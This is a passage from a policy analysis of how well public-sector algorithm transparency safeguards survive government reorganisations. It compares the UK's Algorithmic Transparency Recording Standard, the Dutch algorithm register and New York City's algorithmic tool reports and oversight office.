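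The repository gives the publication date of each record, so anyone could check whether publication slowed after the reorganisation. Departments were hurrying to meet a deadline in late 2025, so their monthly total would probably have fallen in 2026 even if the science department had survived. Arm's-length bodies would be a fairer test, because the team began to help them in July 2025 and the December target did not cover them. If they also published far fewer records after July 2026, while councils went on publishing at the old rate, the reorganisation would be a plausible cause. A second sign would be tools that officials have withdrawn but not marked as retired.

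Another risk, which has little to do with the break-up, is the lack of a published deadline for the rest of the rollout. The team had said that it would extend the rollout to the remaining arm's-length bodies, but without a deadline it is harder to hold the team to that plan. The roadmap's last entries on the standard are the December target and an evaluation, in March 2026, of whether the records increase public understanding and trust. The only future step on the same page concerns data sharing. A government catalogue of data standards still lists the Central Digital and Data Office and the Centre as the standard's maintainers, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard*, though neither unit still exists.

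### A new panel in place of the old board

When the government split up the Centre's work in January 2025, it promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. It published the panel's terms of reference that July, and the panel first met on 2 March 2026, 29 months after the Centre's board had ended. The chair is Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists 14 members, including trade union and local government representatives, Laura Gilbert, and Neil Lawrence, the old board's interim chair.

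The panel is weaker than its name might suggest. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, Tennison (2026) describes it as a pilot and "not a governance body", and writes that it cannot vouch for whether public bodies use AI responsibly. It advises ministers and the digital service, and comments on individual projects such as an AI voice system for government call centres. The panel spent much of its second meeting, on 3 June 2026, discussing the transparency of government AI and the role of the standard, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026). Tennison expected to finish the year with an independent report.

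Seven weeks after that meeting, the government abolished the department whose ministers the panel was supposed to advise. It is unclear what has happened to the panel since. Its official host, the Government Digital Service, survived, so the panel may well have carried on and may yet publish its report. But it is in its pilot year and its initial term is about to end, so the government can end it by not renewing it, as it could with the Centre's board in 2023.

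The break-up may get more scrutiny from Parliament than the closure of the board did. Onwurah asked the three departments to say by 21 August which teams were going where, and promised scrutiny in September. She also expected her committee to look into the effects of the closure in the autumn. Her questions were about digital policy in general, and it is not clear whether the committee has opened a formal inquiry or asked about the standard. The committee has also had to adjust because the department it was set up to oversee no longer exists.

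### Why the duty is not in statute

Members of Parliament have tried several times to give the standard a legal basis, and governments of both parties have resisted. After the Conservatives published their plans for AI regulation in March 2023, a member of the Lords asked about the case for statutory transparency duties. Ministers replied that the standard was "still evolving", according to Parallel Parliament. That doesn't rule out a statutory duty, since a law could require public bodies to publish records while letting officials continue to revise the template.

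The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones has led most of the attempts. In early 2024, with support from the legal charities JUSTICE and Public Law Project (2024), he proposed amendments to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill to make automated decisions in the public sector safer and more transparent. The bill fell when Sunak called a general election in May. As with Canada's AI bill, electoral timing ended the attempt before lawmakers had settled the argument.

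Clement-Jones introduced his own bill in September 2024, two months after Labour took office. According to the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, it would have required public authorities to complete an impact assessment of automated and algorithmic systems and to adopt transparency standards. This went further than the existing standard, under which departments describe a tool but need not assess it before using it. At the second reading, on 13 December 2024, the Labour peer Lord Knight welcomed the bill and urged ministers to address the problem. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*, the government expressed "reservations" and argued that its own data reforms and the transparency standard already covered the bill's concerns.

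At that point the standard had very few records. The government published its scope policy four days after the debate, and on 6 January the minister wrote to a Conservative peer to report the 14 new records (Jones, 2025, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*). Officials must have been working on the policy and the records for months, but the debate gave ministers a reason to show progress. The bill may therefore have helped the standard without becoming law. The standard also made the bill easier to refuse, because ministers could point to it as proof that legislation was unnecessary.

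The bill had its third reading in the Lords on 7 February 2025 and went to the Commons, where it made no further progress before lapsing at the end of the 2024–26 session. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Clement-Jones also tabled amendments to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill, which became law in June 2025 without a duty to publish algorithmic records.

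A statute could have put councils and police forces under the same duty as departments, and given someone outside government the power to ask why a tool was missing. It would not have stopped Burnham from moving the team, since British prime ministers can rearrange departments at will. Under the present policy, ministers could make the standard voluntary again without asking Parliament.

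## The Netherlands: a register that grew while its legal duty was put off

Dutch ministers, like British ones, put off a law, but the Dutch register was much larger. It opened in December 2022, and its entries rose from 675 at the start of 2025 to 1,214 that December, while the governing coalition broke up and the country held an election. In September 2025 the government decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being.

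### From a benefits scandal to a register

The register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority for years wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The authority had used an algorithm to help choose which applications to check. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. In the debate that followed, the House of Representatives passed a motion by Jesse Klaver, then leader of the GreenLeft party, calling on the government to set up an algorithm register. Dutch motions do not legally bind the cabinet, but ministers normally report back on what they have done about them.

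Official sources give different dates for the register's opening. In September 2025 the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) told the House that the register launched in early 2022. Three months earlier, its officials had written early 2023 in an internal note, *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025). The ministry's progress letter of December 2025 gives December 2022, and the OECD's policy database entry, *Algorithm & AI Register* (2025), gives 2024 as the start year.

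The Dutch algorithm register almost certainly launched in December 2022. The House was still pressing for registration in the session that began that September, when it backed a motion by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported after the vote that the ministry was still setting up the central register, so early 2022 is too soon. By July 2023 the government was already promising to bring the register up to date, so 2024 is too late. "Early 2023" is only a few weeks out. Some of the disagreement may come from some people dating the register from its first version and others from its finished form.

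Several public bodies, including the cities of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague and the employee insurance agency, already had their own registers, but Computable noted that these held few algorithms. In the national register, each organisation describes an algorithm's purpose and legal basis, the risks and how it manages them, what a human does with the results, and any impact assessment. The register has three categories: A for high-risk systems as the EU's AI Act defines them, B for other "impactful" algorithms, and C for anything else an organisation chooses to publish. Most algorithms that select people's files for extra checks, the kind at the centre of the benefits scandal, belong in category B.

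### The ministers in charge

The register has been the responsibility of state secretaries, junior ministers with portfolios of their own.

| State secretary | Party | In charge | Position on a legal duty to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond Knops | CDA, Christian Democrat | Until January 2022 | The question first came up in 2021, before the register existed |
| Alexandra van Huffelen | D66, liberal | January 2022 to July 2024 | Set a deadline of 2025 for an up-to-date register |
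| Zsolt Szabó | PVV, far right | July 2024 to June 2025 | Agreed to examine a legal duty |
| Eddie van Marum | BBB, agrarian | June 2025 to February 2026 | "Not (yet)" opportune |
| Willemijn Aerdts and Eric van der Burg | D66 and VVD, conservative-liberal | Since February 2026 | Kept the existing deadlines and announced no law |

It is unclear whether Van Huffelen ever promised a law as well as a deadline. If she did, the decision of September 2025 was a reversal by a successor from another party, and turnover would be a likely explanation. In the June 2025 note, however, officials recorded only that a possible duty had come up several times since 2021, which suggests repeated discussion more than an abandoned commitment.

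Her deadline dates from 7 July 2023, the day her cabinet fell, in a letter promising that the register would be up to date in 2025 and would include at least the high-risk algorithms. A new coalition with the PVV as its largest party took office a year later. Although no statute required the register, the coalition's programme of September 2024 called for more transparency about algorithms, and Szabó kept the 2025 target.

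In a committee debate on 28 January 2025, members of the House asked Szabó to find out whether a legal duty would help to fill the register, and he promised an answer around the summer. The PVV left the government on 3 June, the officials' note is dated 13 June, and Van Marum signed the answer on 9 September. According to the note, officials had discussed their analysis several times with a broad group of public bodies, so they must have done most of the work while Szabó was in office. The arrival of a new state secretary may have delayed the answer but probably did not change the advice.

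### Why the answer was "not yet"

The officials argued to Van Marum that a law would slow registration, take a great deal of time and money, and require an expensive supervisory structure.

They did not explain in the note why a law would slow things down. A plausible reason is that a Dutch bill usually takes years, and organisations might wait for the final definitions before describing systems that could turn out to fall outside them. The ministry's few specialists would also spend their time on the bill instead of helping others complete entries. This is a stronger argument against starting with a law than against ever having one. By mid-2025 the register had existed for two and a half years, its form was settled, and organisations could have kept adding entries while the House debated a bill.

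The objection to the cost of supervision is hard to reconcile with Van Marum's own letter, in which he told the House that complete and correct registration depends entirely on solid supervision. If so, a voluntary register needs supervision as much as a compulsory one, and the cost is a reason to doubt that the voluntary register will ever be complete.

Van Marum proposed instead to turn the Algoritmekader, the government's framework of rules and advice for using algorithms, into a testable standard. An independent IT auditor would compare an organisation's practice with the standard and issue a statement. The organisation's leaders would then answer for that statement to their elected representatives, such as a city council. Central supervisors would rely on the results instead of inspecting every organisation themselves.

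The draft letter attached to the June note had a title that translates as "decision on compulsory self-regulation". The letter Van Marum sent did not include that phrase. He described the audits as work in progress and concluded that a legal duty was "(nog) niet", or not (yet), opportune. The House therefore got no law and no start date for a binding substitute.

The way the ministry reached this advice deserves some suspicion, even if everybody acted in good faith, because it consulted the organisations that would have to register their algorithms. These organisations have reason to resist stricter duties, as Fung, Graham and Weil's account of disclosure would predict. The note's brief description of the discussions does not mention claimants or journalists, who would gain from a duty.

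### What a law could have added

A law could have covered every level of government, but the agreement to register all high-risk systems by the end of 2025 was only between the interior ministry and central government organisations. Municipalities, provinces and water boards had joined the register in large numbers but had no equivalent deadline, even though municipalities run much of the welfare system.

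A legal duty to register algorithms could also have given people outside an organisation the right to object to a missing entry. *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (Dagblad010, 5 December 2026), a news agency summary of reporting in the newspaper de Volkskrant, described an unregistered algorithm at the benefits service, whose treatment of parents had led to the register. Since 2022 the service has used the algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and to offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them found through the algorithm. In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws. For example, staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes.

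This is probably the best single argument for a law, though it is weaker than it seems. The algorithm is meant to help parents, and it was not secret, because the Court of Audit had already written about it publicly. The government's deadline for algorithms of this type was also still a few weeks away. But four years is a long time for such a system, especially in that service, to stay out of a register that parents' experiences had brought about. A law would have given a parent or a regulator something to enforce, though Canada's thin record of impact assessments shows that it would not have ensured an entry.

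The other argument for a law is that it would make the register harder to end. A state secretary could now end it with a letter to the House. Repealing a statute would take a majority in both chambers, and Dutch cabinets often lack one in the Senate. Moe's theory implies that this protection matters most when a hostile successor is likely. The register has not had one so far, which may be why no cabinet has felt much urgency about a law.

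A statute, however, would not have produced the people to do the work. In a June 2025 letter, the social affairs ministry warned that meeting its schedule depended on scarce IT staff, who also had to modernise old systems (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2025). The housing ministry repeated this almost word for word two weeks later. A legally required task is usually easier to fund than a voluntary one, but funding only helps if there are specialists to hire.

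### How the register grew without one

Organisations added about 40 entries a month between January and early September 2025, and about 65 a month from then until 18 December. The increase came after the PVV had left the government and continued through the election campaign and the caretaker period, so registration probably did not depend on who was state secretary. The approaching end-of-year deadline is a better explanation, as it was for the British departments that hurried to publish in late 2025.

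The total also makes the register look better than it is. Of the 1,214 entries, 31 were high-risk systems, 572 were impactful algorithms and 611, just over half, were in the category for everything else. The entries came from 300 organisations, and another 200 had accounts but had published nothing, either because they were still preparing entries or because they used no relevant algorithms.

Nobody seems to know what share of Dutch government algorithms the register covers. In a February 2025 debate, transcribed in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, Doğukan Ergin of the party DENK said that organisations had registered only 4 percent. The register had about 675 entries at the time, so that would mean almost 17,000 algorithms in total. Szabó did not dispute the figure, but Ergin gave no source for it, and the share depends heavily on whether one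 counts every spreadsheet formula or only systems that affect people.

Ergin wanted a simple list of the algorithms that affect people without meaningful human intervention. Szabó advised the House against his motion, arguing that filling the register already met the request. As in Britain, an incomplete voluntary safeguard made it easier to refuse a stricter one.

Most of the pressure on ministries came from the House. Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion followed Klaver's and asked central government to register every new high-risk algorithm, test it against human rights and report yearly by department. Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party brought another motion. In February 2025 a motion by Jesse Six Dijkstra of New Social Contract, then in the governing coalition, asked every ministry for a plan to register its impactful algorithms too. Szabó left that motion to the House's judgement, which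 in Dutch practice means the cabinet does not object.

The plans arrived that summer and show that ministries started with very different numbers of entries in the register. Organisations under the social affairs ministry had 34, including 16 from one agency that exchanges data for municipalities. Economic Affairs had 19, Defence had two, and the housing ministry had one. The prime minister's department also had one, but it had finished its inventory in 2024 and found only one algorithm that qualified. A small number of entries can therefore mean either a complete register or a neglected one, and readers need the inventory to tell which.

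Some ministries had made registration part of their routine. Since 2023, a project group at the justice ministry had helped the ministry's organisations find, document and publish their algorithms, edited the texts into plain language, and held two publication rounds a year. Practices that fitted an existing routine lasted best in the American cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied.

Since the report on 2023, ministries have also described their progress in the annual government-wide report on how central government runs itself. This gives the House a regular occasion to ask about the register without a scandal or a new motion. The process resembles Canada's scheduled reviews, except that the Dutch report covers the number of entries and is not used to reconsider the rules.

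The number of entries is a poor guide to their quality, so Van Marum asked the Auditdienst Rijk, central government's internal audit service, to examine how good and how complete they were. He expected the results in the second quarter of 2026. The auditors were also to study whether the Algoritmekader was practical and could be audited. On 28 October 2026, *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on the municipal news site Gemeente.nu, reported that register entries were incomplete and that many officials found the framework too complex or did not know it. It also reported that algorithms bought from suppliers were a blind spot. These are probably the auditors' results, some months late, because they closely match the two questions the auditors were given.

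If so, they weaken the case Van Marum made in 2025, when he offered the framework as a reason not to legislate, because a framework that officials do not know about cannot replace a law. They do not show that a law would have worked better, since officials can be unaware of a statute too.

### A new cabinet and a new ministry

New Social Contract lost all its seats in the October 2025 election, so Six Dijkstra left the House, but his motion kept its effect. Rob Jetten's D66-led cabinet took office in February 2026, and that July its state secretaries were still citing the motion when they told the House about their plans. In the economic affairs ministry's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), Aerdts and Van der Burg confirmed that central government would register its risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026, though organisations may leave out details that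 would help fraudsters.

That cabinet has not announced a legal duty to register. In the interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), Van der Burg promised research on whether automated risk selection itself needs a specific legal basis, and he included filling the register among the safeguards he wanted to strengthen. The previous cabinet had also begun to consider making a human-rights impact assessment more binding for certain algorithms, with an answer due by the end of 2026. Either project could lead to a law that leaves the register voluntary.

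The larger change was that the new cabinet moved digital affairs from the interior ministry to the economic affairs ministry. In a joint letter of April 2026, the two state secretaries explained that Aerdts now sets the framework for digital government and Van der Burg is responsible for carrying it out. The register arguably involves both roles, but the letter does not assign it to either state secretary. That leaves it in much the same position as the British standard after the science department closed.

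The same letter ended a council that had been meeting since 2025 to advise on the national digital strategy. The previous cabinet had not signed the decree formally establishing it, and the new one decided not to. Aerdts wanted broader advice from changing groups of experts. The council was not an algorithmic safeguard, but it was as easy to end as the board of Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the stated reason was much the same.

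### The coordinating supervisor

The Netherlands also has an oversight body for algorithms that does not belong to any ministry. In 2023 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, set up a directorate to coordinate how regulators supervise algorithms and AI that endanger fundamental rights. The regulators keep their own powers.

The data protection authority cannot make anyone use the register, because registration is not a legal duty. Its influence comes from its powers under data protection law. In October 2024 it advised that organisations may use algorithms to select files for checking, without a special law, if they test for discrimination beforehand and at intervals, a person makes a meaningful judgement before anything happens to the citizen, and the citizen can learn about the selection if a decision follows. The cabinet wrote this advice into its framework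 and cited it as a reason to register these algorithms. The authority is also supervising the tax administration's selection tools under a multi-year programme.

The authority's independence limits what it can do for the government. When the House asked ministers to work out with the authority how to inform citizens about risk selection, Van Marum refused to involve it. He argued in a letter of November 2025 that a supervisor cannot help design policy it will later judge.

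That independence is also the main source of the directorate's durability. EU law requires every member state to have an independent data protection authority, so no Dutch cabinet can abolish the authority that houses the directorate. The directorate itself has less protection, because a cabinet could leave it in place and underfund it. The authority seems not to assume that funding is secure, since it urged the incoming cabinet to invest in the register, the framework and the capacity of supervisors.

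### What EU law holds in place

Dutch public bodies already have some transparency duties that do not depend on the register. Administrative law requires them to give sound reasons for a decision, and the data protection authority considers that this includes saying when an algorithm singled out the file. The EU's data protection regulation requires them to tell people what they do with personal data. Neither law requires a public list of algorithms, and by November 2025 many organisations had not yet mentioned risk selection in their privacy statements.

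The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Organisations must tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. A Dutch government that lost interest in its own register could not repeal these duties.

EU politicians can still delay the legal duty. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and Van Marum was still giving the House that date in November 2025. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as deciding on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. For most government systems the delay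 is 16 months. It was not caused by a change of government in The Hague, and no Dutch government could have prevented it alone.

The Act's narrow reach is a bigger limitation than the delay. By the ministry's count, only 31 of the 1,214 registered algorithms were high-risk systems. The 572 impactful algorithms, which include most of the tools that select people for checks, depend on the national promise. Central government's deadline for meeting that promise is 31 December 2026, eleven months before the first of the postponed EU duties begins.

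## Cities: New York, Amsterdam and Helsinki

No Dutch cabinet has made registration compulsory, so it is unclear what a law would have changed there. New York City comes closer to a test because it has tried several legal bases for its safeguards under the same mayors. Its post of algorithms officer existed only by mayoral order, while City Council laws require a yearly report and an oversight office, which should by now exist. Three mayors have run the city in that time, all elected as Democrats: Bill de Blasio until the end of 2021, Eric Adams for the next four years, and Zohran Mamdani since January 2026. Despite the shared party, Mamdani is a democratic socialist and Adams an avowed capitalist who called himself the "tech mayor".

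### An officer who existed by order

The New York City Council began in 2018 with a law that required a task force to study the city's automated decision systems. The task force took almost a year to hold a public meeting and 18 months to report, according to *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* in the political magazine City & State.

De Blasio responded on 19 November 2019 with Executive Order 50, which created the post of algorithms management and policy officer in the Mayor's Office of Operations. According to *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order to Establish Algorithms Management and Policy* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2019), the officer would write guidelines for agencies, set up a process for them to report their algorithms, and help the public learn how the city used them. A steering committee of agency staff and an advisory committee of appointed members of the public would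 give advice.

New York's reporting was incomplete from the start. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) describes an audit by the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, which found that agencies reported 23 tools for 2020 but the city published only 16. De Blasio was still mayor, so a change of leader cannot explain why seven were missing.

### What Adams discontinued and what he continued

Less than three weeks after taking office, Adams merged the city's scattered technology bodies into a new Office of Technology and Innovation. In section 4 of *Executive Order 3* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2022), he ordered that the algorithms officer "shall be discontinued". The new office would instead guide agencies in the "development, responsible use and assessment" of algorithmic tools. De Blasio's order had lasted 26 months.

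In the same document, Adams also moved three other offices, for cybersecurity, data analytics and information privacy, into the technology office, but he "continued" them, and each kept a head whom the mayor appoints. These three had a stronger legal basis because the City Charter, roughly New York's constitution, provided for each of them, whereas Adams could end the algorithms officer's post simply by revoking his predecessor's order.

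In 2019 the offices for data analytics and privacy were, like the algorithms officer, part of the Mayor's Office of Operations. They all came under the same new mayor and were reorganised on the same day. Legal basis is therefore the most obvious reason for the different outcomes, but not the only possible one. The algorithms officer held a small, new post, while the other offices may have got into the Charter because they already had strong backers, who would have defended them even without Charter status.

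Adams does not seem to have singled out the algorithms officer. He revoked seven executive orders at once, including three issued under Michael Bloomberg, the mayor before de Blasio, and gave consolidation as his reason. The work also continued, and Alex Foard, the former algorithms officer, stayed on as the technology office's executive director for research and collaboration.

About a year later, the office advertised for a director of artificial intelligence and machine learning, at a salary of $75,000 to $140,000. City & State's *New York City embarks on creating an AI strategy* noted that the duties closely resembled those of the post Adams had ended. Foard thought the new director would have more power than he did, because the technology office had more authority over agencies. He said most of his own early work had been about making existing tools public, and that the new director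 would share the work of writing principles for their responsible use.

His view may well be right, but the job had changed from only making sure that the tools were fair and open to leading a general AI strategy. Foard said the office wanted to encourage agencies to look for places where AI could help. Adams's order also left out the two committees, so members of the public lost their promised place in the process. It let the chief technology officer set up oversight committees as he saw fit, and the technology office later convened a panel of experts.

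### A yearly report with a movable host

The Council had already passed Local Law 35 in 2021, before Adams became mayor, although the law takes its number from 2022. It requires every agency to report the algorithmic tools it has used, even once, in the course of a year. The text, which the online archive AGORA's *New York City Council No. 1806-A* reproduces, asks for six things:

- the tool's name and a short description
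- its purpose
- the type and source of the data
- how the agency uses the results
- the part played by any outside supplier
- the month and year when use began, if known

Agencies must report by 31 December, and the mayor's administration must compile their answers for the mayor and the speaker of the Council by 31 March. The law fixes the contents and deadlines and names the Mayor's Office of Operations as the compiler, but it lets the mayor choose any other office. Adams could therefore give the job to the technology office without going back to the Council. This flexibility proved useful because New York's mayors reorganise their offices soon after taking over.

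The law sets no penalty and does not require anyone to check for missing tools. Agencies may also leave out information if publishing it would break another law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation.

The figures in the table come from two reports by the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation: *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, for 2021, and *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), for 2025.

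| Year covered | Mayor that year | Mayor at publication | Tools | Agencies with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | De Blasio | Adams | 21 | 11 |
| 2022 | Adams | Adams | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | Adams | Adams | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | Adams | Adams | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | Adams | Mamdani | 86 | 19 |

The first row, from the 2021 report, uses different definitions from the rest. Agencies began that report under de Blasio's order, and the technology office finished it under the same definitions after Adams had revoked the order. Those definitions covered only "high-priority" tools, meaning those that used AI or personal information. Some of the rise from 21 to 31 may therefore come from the new law's definition.

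From 2022 the definition stayed the same, but more agencies took part. The technology office told the Council in October 2024 that it had worked with 45 agencies in the previous round and had just invited 24 more offices, including the Council, according to the meeting transcripts in citymeetings.nyc's *Local law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). For 2025, 58 agencies took part, but the Council did not. The two agencies that joined that year, the actuary and the city comptroller, added only two of the 31 extra tools, so wider coverage explains little of the latest increase.

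The entries have also become more detailed. For example, the children's services agency uses a model to choose about 3,000 child-protection investigations a year for an extra quality review. In its entry for 2021, the agency explained that the model predicted severe harm to a child within 18 months and that investigators did not see the scores. In its entry for 2025, it added that it had trained the model on about 815,000 past observations and retrained it because policies and practices had changed, and that the model now predicts harm over 24 months. Lawyers or campaigners who follow the agency could use most of this information.

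The technology office also added questions for 2025 about how much a tool does on its own, how often staff use it, and whether the public can read about it elsewhere. It did so after four meetings in Queens libraries the previous summer, each with 10 to 30 people.

Mamdani has been tested less fully than the table suggests. Agencies had to report their 2025 tools by 31 December, the last day of Adams's term. Mamdani named Lisa Gelobter to run the technology office on 10 February (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Announces Key Appointments to Three City Agencies and Offices* (2026)), and the report's file name is dated 27 March, four days before the legal deadline. The new mayor and commissioner therefore published on time information that their predecessors had mostly collected. The first report for which Mamdani's administration will both collect and publish the information is due on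 31 March 2027.

Mayor Mamdani has been willing to end his predecessor's AI projects. City & State reports in *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* that he scrapped the MyCity chatbot, a $500,000 tool that had advised business owners to break the law. A mayor who wants to look careful with AI can drop an embarrassing tool and easily keep the report that lists the city's tools. The report also has regular readers. City & State journalists used the 2025 edition to find out which offices relied on ChatGPT, and Vital City, an urban policy journal, built a data story on it that November in *AI and the City* (2026). These readers would notice if the report stopped, although they are not a powerful lobby.

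### What the 86 tools leave out

The total quadrupled between 2021 and 2025, but the growth was very uneven.

| Agency | Tools for 2021 | Tools for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Mental Hygiene | 1 | 17 |
| Mayor's Office | 0 | 12 |
| Technology office and the bodies it replaced | 0 | 8 |
| Public schools | 3 | 7 |
| Children's services | 2 | 6 |
| Fire | 6 | 5 |
| Police | 3 | 3 |
| Consumer and Worker Protection | 1 | 0 |
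| Buildings | 0 | 0 |

The health department, the Mayor's Office and the technology office account for 36 of the 65 additional tools. Some new entries are fairly harmless. For example, four mayoral offices and at least one agency reported using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and suggesting social media posts, which the law arguably exempts as internal business. Agencies seem to interpret the reporting requirement broadly when disclosure poses no risk to them.

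It is harder to tell whether agencies report sensitive systems as fully. The police department reported three tools in both years, while the city's use of AI grew quickly. That could be accurate, since police forces adopted facial recognition and gunshot detection years ago. It could also reflect how broadly the department defines a single tool, or what it leaves out to protect investigations. Thirty-nine of the 58 agencies reported no tools for 2025, but the reports don't distinguish agencies that searched carefully and found none from agencies that have not looked.

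A missing entry is equally ambiguous. The consumer protection department listed software that planned its inspectors' daily routes for 2021 but nothing for 2025. It may have stopped using the software or decided that the new law did not cover it. A listed tool may also be barely used. For 2021, the correction department listed a system for deciding where to house prisoners, but its entry acknowledged that staff rarely, if ever, used it.

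Two audits by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, are the best outside check on how New York City governs AI. The first covered January 2019 to November 2022, three years under Mayor de Blasio and eleven months under Mayor Adams. Auditors looked at a sample of agencies, including the police and children's services, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. According to Smart Cities Dive, a news site on urban technology, the audit found that agencies had to report some of their AI every year, but no rules covered how they used it.

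DiNapoli's follow-up, published on 27 August 2026, found that as of that April the technology office had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations. The city had a steering committee, definitions of AI and preliminary guidance on chatbots, but it still lacked a complete inventory, consistent standards across agencies and a formal way for the public to raise concerns. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) emphasises how much remained voluntary. Agencies decided for themselves what to report, and risk assessments were consultative or optional.

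Local Law 35 was never meant to produce a complete inventory. The technology office told the Council in 2024 that not all algorithmic tools are AI and that some AI falls outside the law's definition, which covers only tools with a material effect on the public. In 2021 the Council therefore left part of the gap that the auditors found in 2026. The gap existed under both the mayor who created the first safeguards and the mayor who merged them. Mamdani had been in office for only four months by April 2026, too short a time to have caused it.

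### The office that was due in June

Adams's own AI Action Plan of October 2023 set 37 goals for guidelines and reporting but had no legal force. On 16 October 2025, eleven weeks before Adams left office, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation wrote in its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* that it expected to publish new policy documents "imminently". By November the office said that it had "addressed" 35 of the goals, but City & State could not establish which ones it had completed.

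The Council lost patience with voluntary measures and passed the GUARD Act, a package of three bills, on 25 November 2025. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the technology committee and sponsored two of the bills, said in a New York City Council statement that they would give the next administration "an actual system to build on". The three bills became Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 of 2025 (listed in intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025*). The first creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, the second sets minimum standards for agencies' use of AI, and the third requires the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed.

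Council members passed the bill for the office 48 to 0. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office must assess the risks of tools before agencies use them, take complaints and questions from the public, and carry out corrective action. On paper, these duties fill most of the gaps the comptroller found.

The office was due by June 2026 but missed that date. In July, City & State found no sign that it existed, though City Hall told the magazine that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included $1.4 million for six posts. There had been no further announcement by the end of August, and the office does not seem to have opened by early December. This seems to be a delay of about five months so far, but the office may never open.

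The change of mayor is one possible cause. Adams's team had only five weeks between the vote and the end of his term, and Mamdani did not name a head of the technology office until February. At least two other explanations do not depend on who won the election.

The first explanation is money. New York's financial year begins on 1 July, so the posts entered the budget just after the law's deadline. Any mayor would have had to find the money elsewhere to hire staff on time, and Mamdani faced a budget gap he put at $12 billion.

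The other is that the host, the technology office, argued against the bill under Adams. In testimony transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024), Foard warned that the bill "may unintentionally dismantle" the office's own work on risk assessment and its arrangements for the yearly report. He also thought it would take over some of the powers of the city's human rights commission. The technology office has since been answering for the new body's progress. Its leaders have changed, and Gutiérrez said in July 2026 that Gelobter seemed "genuinely excited about guardrails", but career staff may still see the new body as a rival.

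New York has been late with algorithm rules before. A 2021 law requiring employers to test their hiring software for bias had still not taken effect in January 2023, because officials had not finished the detailed rules. The task force that de Blasio set up was also slow while he was still mayor.

The delay in starting the new office could eventually harm the well-established yearly report. The Council's statement places Local Law 35 under the new office. As originally worded, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 199* would have required agencies to report their tools only to that office, although the mayor could still choose who compiled the results. If the final law kept that clause, agencies must file by 31 December 2026 with an office that may not exist. In practice, the technology office can go on collecting the forms.

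The original wording also had the mayor appoint the office's director and required a replacement within 90 days if the director left. The Council calls the office independent, but if the mayor does appoint the director, it is independent of the agencies it reviews and not of City Hall. A future mayor could then weaken the office through the choice of director.

### How much the legal basis explains

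| Safeguard | Legal basis | When Adams took over | When Mamdani took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms officer | Executive order | Absorbed within three weeks | No longer existed |
| Yearly report | Executive order, then statute | Continued under a new host | Continued, on time |
| AI Action Plan | Guidance | Did not exist | Left in place, with no new guidance by August 2026 |
| Office of Algorithmic Accountability | Statute | Did not exist | Missed its deadline |

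Advocates of legislation would cite the first two rows, which fit Lewis's finding that a statute protected American federal agencies. A mayor acting alone could end the officer's post, and did so almost at once. Two mayors in a row have kept the report, which neither could end without the Council.

The rows are not independent, however. The Council had already passed Local Law 35, so Adams could abolish the officer's post knowing that agencies would keep reporting. If the law had failed, he might have kept the post, or City Hall might have dropped the reporting as well. The 2021 report is slight evidence that reporting would have continued for at least a time without the law, because the technology office completed it under the old rules after Adams had revoked them. Foard and his colleagues already had the forms and contacts, and finishing the report was probably easier than explaining why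 they had stopped.

The algorithms officer and the report differ in kind as well as in legal basis, since one was a post created by order and the other is a document required by law. A reorganisation is bound to disturb a post, which has a salary and a place in the hierarchy. A report takes a few people a few months, and agencies can copy most of last year's answers. The three Charter offices that Adams continued are a closer match for the algorithms officer, and they also suggest that a basis in law helps a safeguard survive, but there were only three of them.

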